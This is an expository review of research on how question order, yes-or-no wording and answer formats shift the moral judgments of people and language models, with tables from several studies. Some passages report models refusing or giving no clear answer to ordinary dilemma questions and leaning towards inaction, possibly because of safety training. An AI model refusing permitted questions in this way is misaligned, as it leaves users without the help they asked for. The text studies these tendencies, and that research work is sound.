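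Schwitzgebel and Cushman followed this up in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), using trolley cases and a version of the disease problem. Philosophers again showed order and framing effects at least as large as those of other academics. Making them wait before answering and encouraging them to think about other versions of the case did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among participants who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issue. Knowing the literature on a dilemma evidently does not stop the previous dilemma from influencing a person's verdict, which is a reason to doubt that training on the same literature would stop this in a model.

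These results concern unusual cases on which people may have no firm opinion. Demaree-Cotton expects smaller effects on everyday moral questions, because research outside ethics has found that framing matters less when people hold strong attitudes. She says this still needs testing.

### A regularity in human order effects

In the Gallup poll, order changed how many people trusted each politician, but it barely changed how often a respondent trusted one and not the other. This happened 22.1% of the time in one order and 22.5% in the other. Wang and Busemeyer had predicted this regularity, called the quantum question (QQ) equality. To state it for any two yes-or-no questions A and B, let P_AB be the probability of a pair of answers when A comes first, and P_BA the probability when B comes first. Then define

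q = [P_AB(A yes, B no) + P_AB(A no, B yes)] − [P_BA(A yes, B no) + P_BA(A no, B yes)].

The QQ equality is q = 0, meaning that a person's two answers conflict equally often in both orders. Probability theory does not require this. Different people answer in each order, so the two answers could conflict 30% of the time in one order and 10% in the other. Yet Wang, Busemeyer and colleagues found in 2014 that the equality held closely across 72 datasets, most of them national surveys.

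The name comes from the mathematics of quantum theory and does not imply that the brain is a quantum computer. In Wang and Busemeyer's model, an arrow represents a person's state of mind. Answering a question turns the arrow to the direction that represents the answer, so the next question starts from a different state. In the simplest version, the chance that the second answer differs from the first depends only on the angle between the directions for the two questions. That angle is the same in both orders, so the share of people whose two answers differ is too, although the share saying yes to each question can change.

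However, Kang proves that ordinary repetition can also produce the equality. Suppose that a respondent repeats their first answer with probability r and otherwise answers the second question afresh. If the shares who say yes to A and B in first place are u and v, the answers disagree with probability

(1 − r)[u(1 − v) + (1 − u)v]

in either order. Asking A first changes the share saying yes to B from v to v + r(u − v).

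With u = 0.50 for Clinton, v = 0.68 for Gore and r = 0.4, this model predicts that 57% of respondents will trust Clinton when asked about him second, and 61% will trust Gore when asked about him second, almost exactly as in the poll. It also predicts 30% disagreement, which is too high, because it assumes that trust in one man is unrelated to trust in the other unless the respondent is repeating an answer. If some groups of voters trust both men more than other groups do, disagreement falls while the predicted order effects stay the same. Kang shows that a mixture of groups still satisfies the equality if each group does and the proportions are the same in both orders.

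But repetition does not explain human order effects in general. It predicts that they grow with the gap between u and v, and Kang notes that Wang and colleagues found almost no such relationship, with a correlation of 0.04. Repetition also cannot produce contrast effects, and it does not fit the trolley results. To lower approval of the switch from 94% to 78%, r would have to be about 0.35, which would also raise approval of the footbridge from 48% to 64%. Lanteri and colleagues found that approval of the footbridge was 46% in their experiment.

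A violation of the equality can be informative too. If people repeat a yes more readily than a no, q is no longer zero unless the two questions are equally likely to get a yes when asked first. Suppose that 70% say yes to A when it is asked first and 30% say yes to B when it is. Suppose also that people repeat a yes 60% of the time and a no 20% of the time, and otherwise answer the second question as they would have if it had come first. Their two answers will then disagree 27% of the time when A comes first and 43% of the time when B does. Kang hoped to use patterns like this to learn how a language model answers related questions.

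### Testing a model within one conversation

Many experiments on models' value judgments start a new conversation for every question. This prevents order effects, because the model's input does not include the earlier question. The QQ equality also holds automatically, because the two answers are independent of each other in either order. People usually answer a whole questionnaire in one sitting, so comparing their order effects with those of a model tested in separate conversations would make the model look more consistent for a reason unrelated to its values. Order effects can still occur when someone asks a chatbot several related questions in one conversation.

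Kang therefore kept both questions in one conversation. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the first question and record the model's probabilities for the two permitted answers.
2. Make two copies of the conversation, and insert one of the answers into each as the model's own reply.
3. Ask the second question in each copy and record the probabilities again.
4. Weight each copy by the probability of its first answer, then repeat everything with the questions in the opposite order.

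The test used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the small model whose saturated answers left little variation to study. Order had large effects on many of the 18 pairs. In one pair written for the test, one candidate for a software job had a two-year employment gap and another had changed jobs five times in six years. The model's probability of recommending an interview for the second candidate was 56 percentage points lower when it had already judged the first. Its answer about the first candidate did not depend on the order. The descriptions stayed the same, and a recruiter who put both candidates into one conversation would have no reason to expect such a large effect.

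Kang counted the equality as satisfied if q was within 0.02 of zero, and 5 of the 18 pairs passed. But order hardly affected three of those five, so they would have passed under almost any explanation. In another of the five, the probability of answering yes to each question changed by 39 points with the order, although the two answers always agreed. In the Clinton-Gore pair, one politician's rating fell by 28 points when he came second and the other's rose by 46. The value of q for this pair was 0.18, but that is the average of two very different values, −0.56 with one assignment of the labels A and B and 0.92 with the other.

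These results cannot show how the model produces its answers. When both answers are nearly certain, they disagree either almost never or almost always, so q tends to be close to −1, 0 or 1 whatever process produces the answers. Distinguishing repetition from other explanations requires measuring how the chance of a second answer varies with the first, but a saturated model's answers often barely vary. The survey-respondent persona did not help. Six of the eight pairs that Kang retested with it violated the equality. In one of them, q went from −0.01 to −1 because the model's answers never disagreed in one order and always disagreed in the other.

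Other models may also be sensitive to earlier questions. In *CAPE* (2025), which Kang cites, Sandhan and colleagues gave models personality tests with the conversation history included, and found that some models were more sensitive to question order than others.

### A comparison of people, Claude and GPT-4o

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, compare order effects in people and in two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They gave the models tasks that Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji had given people in 2019, with each task in a single conversation. In the main scenario, a man and a woman have both performed surgery, and "Person X" says that the man is more likely to be a doctor. The respondent rates this remark from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence.

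In one experiment, where respondents could also share money with Person X, naming the man or the woman first made no detectable difference to people's or Claude's ratings. It had a small effect on GPT-4o's, whose median ratings differed by a quarter to half a point. This is weak evidence that Claude was less sensitive to order than GPT-4o, because Claude gave nearly every remark it disliked the lowest possible rating and every remark it approved of the highest, which left little room for order to change its ratings. When the scenario involved butchers, firefighters or construction workers, Claude's ratings were less extreme, and order affected both models but not people. In the first doctor experiment, order affected neither people nor the two models. In the doctor scenario, the version that named the woman first also reworded the remark, from the man being more likely to be a doctor to the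 woman being less likely, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of order.

Another experiment tested probability estimates rather than value judgments. Respondents knew that one of two colleagues was a doctor and the other a nurse. They then learned which of them had performed surgery and estimated the chance that this person was the doctor. Vitali and Banaji asked how many doctors and nurses perform surgery either before or after the other estimates. They measured the effect of order with a rank correlation, which is 0 when answers in the two orders overlap completely and 1 when every answer in one order is higher than every answer in the other.

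| Respondents | Average estimate for a man, surgery question first / last | Average estimate for a woman, surgery question first / last | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82% / 91% | 70% / 84% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 95% / 96% | 93% / 98% | 0.54 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% / 96% | 100% / 98% | 0.74 |

The models were much more sensitive to order than people when measured by rank correlation, but people's answers changed more in percentage points. The rank correlation is high for Claude because its answers varied so little that a change of a few points was enough to separate the two sets. GPT-4o refused to answer the surgery question when it came first, so the researchers added an instruction to give its best guess, which further complicates its result.

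Claude's change was also reasonable. It always said that no nurses perform surgery, which implies that anyone who has performed surgery must be the doctor. It always gave a probability of 100% when it had already said this, compared with a median estimate of 95% when it had not. The earlier question led it to an answer more consistent with its own beliefs, just as a question about one country's reporters can remind people to treat another country's reporters the same way.

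The same reasoning casts doubt on the charge of hypocrisy in the paper's title. In the final experiment, respondents first used sex as evidence when estimating who was a pilot and who was a flight attendant, and later rated Person X's remark about the surgeons. People's median ratings were 3 to 4, GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1. Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models condemned someone else for reasoning as they had just done. But if no nurses perform surgery, a man and a woman who have both performed surgery are equally certain to be doctors, and Person X is wrong. In the earlier experiment, both models estimated that no nurses perform surgery in at least 99% of runs, compared with 35% of people. The charge of inconsistency therefore fits many of the people better than it fits the models, although inconsistency could still explain why the models rated the remark as unfair rather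 than just inaccurate.

### What a matched test with dilemmas would need

Neither Kang nor Vitali and Banaji gave models the switch and footbridge cases in sequence, so their tests do not match the design of the human experiments. A closer match would present both cases to a model in one conversation, with the wording and answer options that people saw, and repeat this many times in each order. Researchers would then compare how often the model approves of the action in each case when that case comes first and when it comes second.

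The switch and push dilemmas make it easy to tell apart different explanations for order effects. If a model tends to repeat its previous verdict, it should become more willing to push the man after approving of the switch, and less willing to flip the switch after condemning the push. If it responds as people do, the order should mainly affect its verdict on the switch. If the model nearly always gives the same answer to a dilemma, researchers would also need to compare the probabilities it assigns to each answer.

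Researchers can also choose a model's answer to the first dilemma by inserting it into the conversation, as Kang did, which they cannot do with human participants. If the switch verdict changes when the inserted footbridge verdict changes, the model is responding to its own apparent earlier reply. If the switch verdict is equally harsh after either reply, the effect comes from the footbridge case itself. Asking an unrelated first question of similar length would show how much of the change comes from having any earlier exchange.

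## Yes-or-no wording and the preference for inaction

Someone with a settled view should give opposite answers to "Should I tell her?" and "Should I keep it from her?" Cheung and colleagues found that most of the language models they tested tended to answer "no", so reversing a question could reverse their advice. They also found that models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. These tendencies are separate, but researchers can't distinguish them with a single yes-or-no question, because answering "no" usually also means recommending inaction.

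Psychologists call the preference for inaction omission bias. People tend to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting, so they often choose not to act. Yeung's *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality* combined 21 samples of people from 13 articles and found an average effect of 0.80 on a scale nearly the same as Cohen's d. This is equivalent to a difference between 67% and 33% and is larger than the average effect of gain-or-loss wording. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.09), and it mixes judgments of blame with decisions about what to do.

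A preference for inaction can be reasonable. Many moral philosophers, and most legal systems, treat doing harm as worse than allowing it. There is no similar justification for yes-no bias, which is a tendency to favour one of the two answers whatever the question.

### One dilemma, four questions

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the case of a driver who has hit a deer and left it badly injured at the roadside. A friend in the car knows how to kill the deer humanely. In one version the friend waits for the driver's instruction, and in the other the friend will kill the deer unless the driver intervenes. If the driver does nothing, the deer goes on suffering in the first version and dies quickly in the second.

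The driver can also ask about each version in two ways, which makes four questions. The table shows how three imaginary advisers would answer them: one who wants to end the deer's suffering, one who always prefers inaction and one who always says no.

| Friend's position | Driver's question | Wants to end the suffering | Prefers inaction | Says no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Should I tell my friend to do it? | Yes | No | No |
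| Waiting | Should I refrain from telling my friend to do it? | No | Yes | No |
| About to act | Should I stop my friend? | No | No | No |
| About to act | Should I refrain from stopping my friend? | Yes | Yes | No |

The advisers who prefer inaction and who say no give the same answers until the driver asks about refraining.

A real model may have all three tendencies to some degree, and the four questions together can measure each one. Suppose a model answers yes to them 30%, 40%, 20% and 70% of the time, in the order of the table. Its average is 40%, so it leans towards no. It recommends inaction in 70%, 40%, 80% and 70% of its answers, an average of 65%. It favours the deer's death in 30%, 60%, 80% and 70%, an average of 60%. The other two tendencies don't affect each average, because "yes" means acting in half of the questions and killing the deer in half of them, and acting kills the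 deer in half of them.

### Four older models and three samples of people

Cheung and colleagues tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, which newer models have since replaced. They asked the models either to give advice or to answer as a research participant would.

Their first study compared the models with 285 people from a representative US sample on 22 dilemmas. Nine were collective action problems, such as whether to save water in a drought, where self-interest conflicts with the common good. The models chose the altruistic option in these more often than people did. The other 13 dilemmas set costs and benefits against a moral rule, in cases such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing. The models endorsed inaction in these more often than people did.

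*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not acting broke a moral rule. Respect for rules therefore can't fully explain the preference, though it could produce the same pattern in most trolley cases, where acting also means breaking a rule against killing.

Some of the models' apparent altruism may also be a preference for leaving things as they are. On questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. 404 Media gives the example of someone who hates their job but helps many people by doing it.

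The second study gave the models and 474 people logically equivalent rewordings. The models again preferred inaction. Most of them also leaned towards "no", but the people did not. GPT-4o was the exception in an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*.

For their third study, Cheung and colleagues gave 491 people and four models everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. The questions asked either about doing something or about not doing it. Switching between the two wordings shifted people's choices by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the models' choices by 9.8 to 33.7 points, depending on the model. A 33.7-point shift would mean that at least a third of a model's paired answers contradicted each other.

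The human figure of 4.6% is less informative about individuals because it is a net shift, in which opposite reversals cancel out. Individuals could well contradict themselves more often than that, given the 14% reversal rate in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest. The comparison does show that people as a group leaned much less in one direction than the models did.

People are also affected by this kind of wording on some subjects. Schuman and Presser discuss an American experiment from 1940 on public speeches against democracy. The share of respondents who said the government should not allow such speeches was about 20 points higher than the share who said it should forbid them. This may be because "forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow", rather than because people generally lean towards "no". Dilemmas about roommates and family dogs contain fewer harsh-sounding words, and people's answers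 to them may be steadier for that reason.

### Chatbot training as a possible cause

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the two biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the raw text predictor, the chatbot Meta made from it, and Centaur. Other researchers had made Centaur by training Llama 3.1 on about 10 million answers that people gave in 160 psychology experiments. The chatbot had strong omission and yes-no biases, while the raw model and Centaur did not.

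Cheung and colleagues concluded that the biases probably come from post-training. Maier, one of the three, told Dolan that people's ratings of a chatbot's replies are not enough to detect such biases. This is plausible, because a rater normally compares replies to one prompt. A cautious "no" can look sensible whether the question is about leaving a call or staying on it, and the rater doesn't normally see the two answers together. Companies also train chatbots to avoid causing harm, which could make both inaction and refusal more likely.

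The comparison is stronger evidence than a difference between two companies' chatbots would be, because all three versions began with the same first stage of training. Centaur's results also suggest that additional training does not always produce the biases. But the evidence has several weaknesses:

- It comes from one family of models, and other companies use different data and methods.
- It compares the raw model with the finished chatbot. Meta's post-training had several steps, and the comparison cannot show whether human ratings, safety training or example conversations made the difference.
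- The raw model may have seemed unbiased only because it was undecided, a problem that also affects Moore and colleagues' comparison.

Post-training doesn't always push models towards "no", either. In one of Himmelreich's tests, GPT-4o-mini said yes to pulling the lever in the switch case under every version of the prompt, including one that swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". If post-training is responsible for these tendencies, its effect depends on the model.

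### A claim about reasoning that depended on the prompt

A model's bias towards one answer, or its reluctance to answer, can look like a moral theory. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reported that o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, gave far more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which answers without reasoning first. Each prompt named a dilemma without describing it, asked what the user should do, and required a yes or no and the number of deaths.

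Himmelreich repeated the test in March 2026 with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two newer reasoning models, o3-mini and o3. (OpenAI had withdrawn o1-mini.) He then varied the prompt. The table gives the share of replies that said yes to the sacrifice.

| Model | Switch, original prompt | Switch, scene described | Switch, "morally permissible" | Footbridge, original prompt | Footbridge, scene described |
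|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 94% | 97% | 5% | 43% |

With the original prompt, GPT-4o appears far less utilitarian than the reasoning models in the switch case, mostly because it refused or gave no clear answer in 69% of its replies. It said no in only 17%. Once the prompt described the scene, all four models said yes almost every time. GPT-4o-mini also said yes every time to the original prompt without any reasoning, but this is weak evidence of a utilitarian view because the model tends to say yes.

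The footbridge results give the original claim more support. When the prompt described the scene, the two reasoning models endorsed the push in 71% and 43% of replies, while the other two models never did. But with the original prompt, o3-mini refused to answer 86% of the time and o3 55%, and both answered "no" more often than "yes".

Himmelreich reports that the large effects of changing the prompt range from 69 to 100 percentage points. Not all of these shifts are contradictions. GPT-4o-mini almost never said the user should push the man but called the push morally permissible in 92% of replies, and a person could consistently hold both views. Describing the scene is a cleaner change because the question stays the same, although the description gives the model details it would otherwise have to recall.

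Even the same prompt gave different results on different days. On the original switch question, 30% of GPT-4o's replies were yes on 5 March and 14% on 14 March, although OpenAI's system reported the same model version both times. Himmelreich suspects a change in safety filtering outside the model. Researchers who test two wordings on different days may mistake a difference between days for an effect of wording.

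### Inaction in more models

Lee and colleagues tested 13 models on 218 scenarios built like the deer case. They measured omission bias as the share of scenarios where a model said no to both versions. Because they asked only the questions in which "no" means inaction, this share also includes any lean towards the word "no". The table shows some of their results, with the rates that coin flips would produce.

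| Respondent | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome favoured in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 0.5% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |

Two of the small models favoured the same outcome in both versions less often than expected by chance. In each of the three families where Lee and colleagues tested two sizes, the larger model said no to both versions less often. Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely said no to both, but it said yes to both in almost a quarter of scenarios, and answering yes to both is just as inconsistent. GPT-4o, which Cheung and colleagues also tested, had no preference for inaction in this test.

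These rates are higher than a typical set of dilemmas would produce. Lee and colleagues had a model answer each scenario from the standpoint of five moral theories, and kept scenarios where at least two theories consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The eight models in their main test answered no to both versions 30% of the time on the selected scenarios, compared with 17% on a random sample from the full set. They did not test people, so the results don't show whether these models prefer inaction more than people do.

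They also tried four ways of making the eight models think before answering. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the share of double noes from 30% to 14%, but double yeses rose from 6% to 14%, so the share of consistent pairs rose only from 64% to 72%. Asking for a general moral principle first had a similar but smaller effect. In the other two methods, the model gave a tentative answer and then argued against it or imagined the reverse situation. These raised the share of double noes to 40% and 57%. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that has already chosen inaction uses its reasoning to justify that answer.

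### Yes-no bias in newer models, with and without reasoning

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models whether they agreed with statements about 14 dilemmas, worded as "They should do this" and "They should not do this". Four small open-weight models agreed with 24% of the positive statements and disagreed with 77% of the negative ones, so they disagreed about three-quarters of the time with either wording. They may have leaned towards disagreement or given too little weight to the word "not". Commercial models were mostly more stable. The version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering was 57% less sensitive to the wording than the version that does not.

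Forcing models to agree or disagree caused part of the inconsistency. People who read a sample of the replies in full found that the agree-or-disagree answers overstated real endorsement of the proposed acts by 38%, because some models were hedging or declining to judge. In 13% of those replies, the model's reasoning contradicted its stated decision.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) is a closer match to the original experiment. Huang gave ten newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models 20 dilemmas based on Cheung and colleagues' materials, tested most of the models at several reasoning settings, and collected 1.35 million replies. The main comparison used two yes-or-no questions, whether the model approved of an act and whether it opposed it.

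A model that says no to both questions may be biased towards the word "no", towards the place where "no" appears in the instructions, or towards rejecting whatever the question proposes. To separate these, Huang reversed the printed order of the answers and also replaced the words with letters, such as A for yes and B for no. A bias towards the word should disappear when letters replace it, and a bias towards a place should produce the opposite answer when the order is reversed. Any bias that remains after both changes is towards rejecting what the question proposes.

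The largest yes-no biases came almost entirely from the word "yes" or "no" and where it appeared. Several of the newest models seemed to give matching answers to the approve and oppose questions, but only because different biases cancelled out. On Huang's measure, where 0 means no bias, GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had an overall bias of only −0.08 but a bias of 0.42 towards one verdict. When Huang instead reversed the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues had done, the bias towards that verdict fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero.

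Reasoning reduced the overall bias in some models, moving the measure closer to zero by 0.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4 mini's bias rose from 0.01 without reasoning to 0.19 at the low setting and 0.11 at the high one. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most intensive setting nearly removed the preference for a position in the list, but the preference for a particular word remained. Some of the low settings hardly tested reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, wrote no reasoning in 99% of its replies at that setting.

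A measured bias near zero also had different explanations in different models. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas, where even a weak bias would have changed its answers, so its consistency there was real. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, and it had two strong biases in opposite directions. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning was so decisive that Huang could not tell how easily wording would sway it on a harder dilemma. Huang did not test new participants, so the claim that people lack this bias still rests on Cheung and colleagues' samples.

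Huang also removed the yes-or-no question and asked models to say in their own words what they would do. Two other models then classified each reply. Of about 23,000 replies, both classifiers found a clear choice in 97.5%. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, and every disagreement was about whether the model had chosen an option at all. These disagreements fit a warning from Elkins and Chun, who found that a model used as a judge tended to turn hedges and refusals into verdicts. In Huang's study, the choices closely followed the ratings that the same models gave on numerical scales, with a median correlation of 0.87.

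Researchers should therefore get a better idea of which option a model favours from free text. Free text may not protect someone who asks a chatbot for advice, because "Should I stay on the call?" is already a yes-or-no question, even if the reply runs to several paragraphs.

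## Answer labels, option order and scales

Answer formats other than yes-or-no can also influence answers. A response-format effect is a change in an answer caused by the labels, the order of the options, the scale or the way of answering. Survey researchers documented many of these effects in people long before anyone looked for them in language models.

### How answer formats affect people

Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Schuman and Presser asked some Americans whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and asked others whether they agreed that social conditions are more to blame. About 60% agreed with the first statement and 57% with the second. These figures add up to 117%, so if one group had seen both statements and agreed with them at these rates, at least 17% would have agreed with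 both. When a third group had to choose between the two, 46% blamed individuals.

The verb in a question can also change people's answers. When Schuman and Presser in 1974 repeated the 1940 experiment about speeches against democracy, 28% of respondents said the government should forbid such speeches, but 44% said it should not allow them. *Wording effects in moral judgments* (O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2010) cites a later meta-analysis by Holleman that found the same reluctance to forbid in research on attitudes.

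Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier note in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (2025) that people tend to favour early options when they read a list (primacy) and late options when they hear one (recency). In one of Schuman and Presser's experiments, 64% of respondents thought there would still be plenty of oil in 25 years when interviewers read that option first, and 77% when they read it last.

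Adding a middle option typically raises the share of people who choose it by 10 to 20 percentage points, but usually changes the balance between the two sides much less. An explicit "don't know" option has a similar effect. Schuman and Presser asked about a farm trade bill that hardly anyone could have heard of. About 30% of people gave an opinion when the question did not mention "don't know", and about 10% when it did. Unlike agreeing with both statements about crime, these changes are not contradictions, because the new option lets people say something they could not say before.

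Moral terms seem to matter less than these survey formats. O'Hara and colleagues had 740 people in the US rate their agreement with statements calling 15 acts "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy", with or without "morally" in front. On a nine-point scale, the average ranged from 5.45 for "blameworthy" to 5.81 for "wrong", and adding "morally" lowered it by about 0.2. The terms made more difference for some kinds of act, such as disgusting ones, but even then the averages stayed on the same side of the midpoint. By comparison, changing the order of the trolley cases moved their average rating by 1.2 points.

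### Choosing, rating and matching

Some changes in the way of answering have much larger effects. Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, report six studies in which 719 people judged pairs of killings. A conference poster by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, gives the details. In each pair, one person kills someone directly and violently to save 100 others, and another kills someone indirectly, through some intervening mechanism, to save five. The direct killing is more repugnant but saves 20 times as many lives. Participants compared the two in one of three ways:

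- Choice: They say which act is more morally right.
- Rating: They rate how right or wrong each act is, and the higher rating shows which one they favour.
- Matching: One of the numbers of lives saved is missing, and they fill in the number that would make the two acts equally right.

A participant's answer to a matching question implies a choice between the two options. Suppose a participant writes that the direct killing would have to save 30 people to be as right as the indirect killing that saves five. This implies that a direct killing that saves 100 is more right than the indirect one, whereas an answer of 500 would imply that it is less right.

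In the last study, 134 undergraduates did the matching task in one session and chose or rated in another, about two weeks apart. Their answers favoured the direct killing in 86% of pairs when they matched and 53% when they chose or rated (54% for choosing, 52% for rating). Given the 86% and 53% figures, between 33% and 61% of the judgments reversed. Some would have reversed in two weeks anyway, but random reversals should not all favour the same act. The effect size was d = 0.81, slightly above the average of 0.67 that McDonald and colleagues found for gain-or-loss wording in within-subject experiments.

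Asking for a number of lives probably makes people give more weight to numbers. It also implies that some number would be enough, so a person who thinks nothing could make up for a violent killing has no natural answer to give. Landy and colleagues conclude that people at least sometimes construct moral judgments on the spot, as psychologists have argued about consumer choices.

Seeing the two acts side by side also changed the ratings. When each person saw only one kind of killing, the average rating was 0.13 for the direct one and 1.32 for the indirect one. When people saw both on the same page, the averages were 0.59 and 0.50. Landy and colleagues call this a reversal, although the last two figures are nearly equal. The change may also be reasonable, since it is easier to appreciate 100 lives when comparing them with five.

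### Survey questions put to models

In a design that later researchers built on, Tjuatja and colleagues altered survey questions in ways known to change people's answers, such as reversing the options, and in ways that should not, such as adding typing errors. A model that resembled people would change its answers in the first case but not the second. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises their finding that nine models, given 2,578 pairs of questions, generally did not show this pattern. Training on human preferences made the models less sensitive to the alterations that affect people's answers and more sensitive to those that should not matter. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so this finding is now mainly of historical interest.

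Rupprecht and colleagues extended the design to 62 questions from the World Values Survey. They tested nine models with ten kinds of change, repeated each version 25 times and collected 167,400 answers. All nine models showed a recency effect. Llama 3.1 8B chose an option more than 20 times as often when reversing the list moved it from first place to last. The models therefore resembled people who hear a list rather than people who read one. The larger models also moved towards the centre of the scale when it had an explicit middle option, as people do. For nearly every model, the most disruptive change was paraphrasing the question and reversing the options together.

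Larger models seemed more robust. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often gave exactly the same distribution of 25 answers to the original and altered versions of over half the questions, while Llama 3.2 1B did so for under 5%. But random variation lowers these percentages, as does sensitivity to format. If a model says yes 60% of the time, two sets of 25 answers to the same question will contain the same number of yeses only about 12% of the time. Rupprecht and colleagues found that smaller models' answers varied more when a question was repeated, so some of these models' apparent sensitivity to format was probably chance.

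Models do not reliably share people's tendency to agree. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. A yes-or-no format changed the models' answers significantly, but in English it pushed them towards "no". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". Both papers used questions with correct answers, not value judgments, but models also differ in their bias towards "yes" or "no" in moral dilemmas.

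### Driverless cars and the letters A and B

Oh and Demberg showed that a format effect can be mistaken for a moral preference. They re-examined a study by Takemoto that used scenarios from the Moral Machine experiment, in which a driverless car's brakes fail and the respondent decides which of two groups should survive. Takemoto labelled the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2" and reported that most models, like people, preferred to save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

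Oh and Demberg repeated the test with Llama 2 7B and got nearly identical results. They then changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" in the same 50,000 scenarios. Almost all of the model's valid answers were now "(B)", and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed.

A model that always answers "(B)" should not appear to have any preferences, but it did because Takemoto's program had distributed the groups unevenly between the two cases. In the scenarios about numbers, a model that always chose Case 1 would have seemed to favour larger groups, because that choice counted as favouring the larger group 6,256 times and the smaller group 2,086 times. In the scenarios about species, it would have seemed to favour pets, because choosing Case 1 counted as favouring pets 6,278 times and humans 2,039 times.

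Oh and Demberg generated new scenarios that divided the groups evenly. Two versions of OLMo, an open model, chose Case 2 in 99% and 96% of these and showed almost no preference on most of the dimensions tested. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still had preferences, but many differed from those Takemoto had reported. Oh and Demberg then tested four models with 16 versions of the prompt. The first three columns of figures show how often the answer differed from the one given to the original prompt.

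| Model | Labels changed to (A) and (B) | Contents of the two cases swapped | Two vertical bars added as separators | Same answer in all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 52% | 25% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 78% | 12% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 43% | 28% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 19% | 11% | 13% |

Some of these changes are due to chance, because the researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6. They did not report how often a model contradicted itself when the prompt stayed the same. The disagreement measured when separators were added gives a rough upper limit on the effect of chance, since separators can only add to the disagreement that sampling causes. For Llama 3.1 70B, chance explains at most about 11 of the 20 percentage points in the first column.

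Format also mattered less when the model had a stronger preference. In scenarios that differed in only one respect, Llama 3.1 70B gave inconsistent answers 16% of the time when choosing between humans and pets, and 70% of the time when choosing between men and women. Although the model preferred humans to pets, its answers about them were inconsistent 54% of the time when the prompt listed Case 2 before Case 1. The model could generally do the task. When one case killed people and the other spared them, it chose to spare them more than 99% of the time on average under the original labels.

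Oh and Demberg conclude that the models were incapable of complex moral reasoning. By contrast, they expect small changes in format to leave people's values largely unaffected. But they did not test people, and Landy and colleagues' results show that changing how people answer can reverse their moral judgments too. Oh and Demberg's evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that a preference measured with one set of labels may come from the labels.

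### People and models given the same changes

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and five open-weight models the same altered instructions for rating how offensive a text was and naming the emotion in it. Changing the set of labels shifted both people's and models' answers. One change replaced five phrases, from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive", with a scale from 1 to 7.

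Reversing the labels affected people's offensiveness ratings, but less than it affected the models'. Misspelled instructions or labels also affected people less overall, though misspelled emotion labels had a detectable effect on them. Neither task involved judging what is right or wrong, so the results may not apply to moral dilemmas. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have seemed steadier because some of them stopped reading the instructions after the first few texts.

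People and models are both sensitive to the choice of labels and to a middle option. Both also respond to the order of the options, but the twentyfold change in Llama 3.1 8B is far larger than the 13-point shift on the oil question. Survey research has no well-known human equivalent of a model's tendency to pick "(B)" almost regardless of what it stands for. A possible reason is that a person usually decides on an option and then reports its letter, whereas a model that must reply with one letter computes a probability for the letter itself. That probability can reflect how often the letter followed similar text in training.

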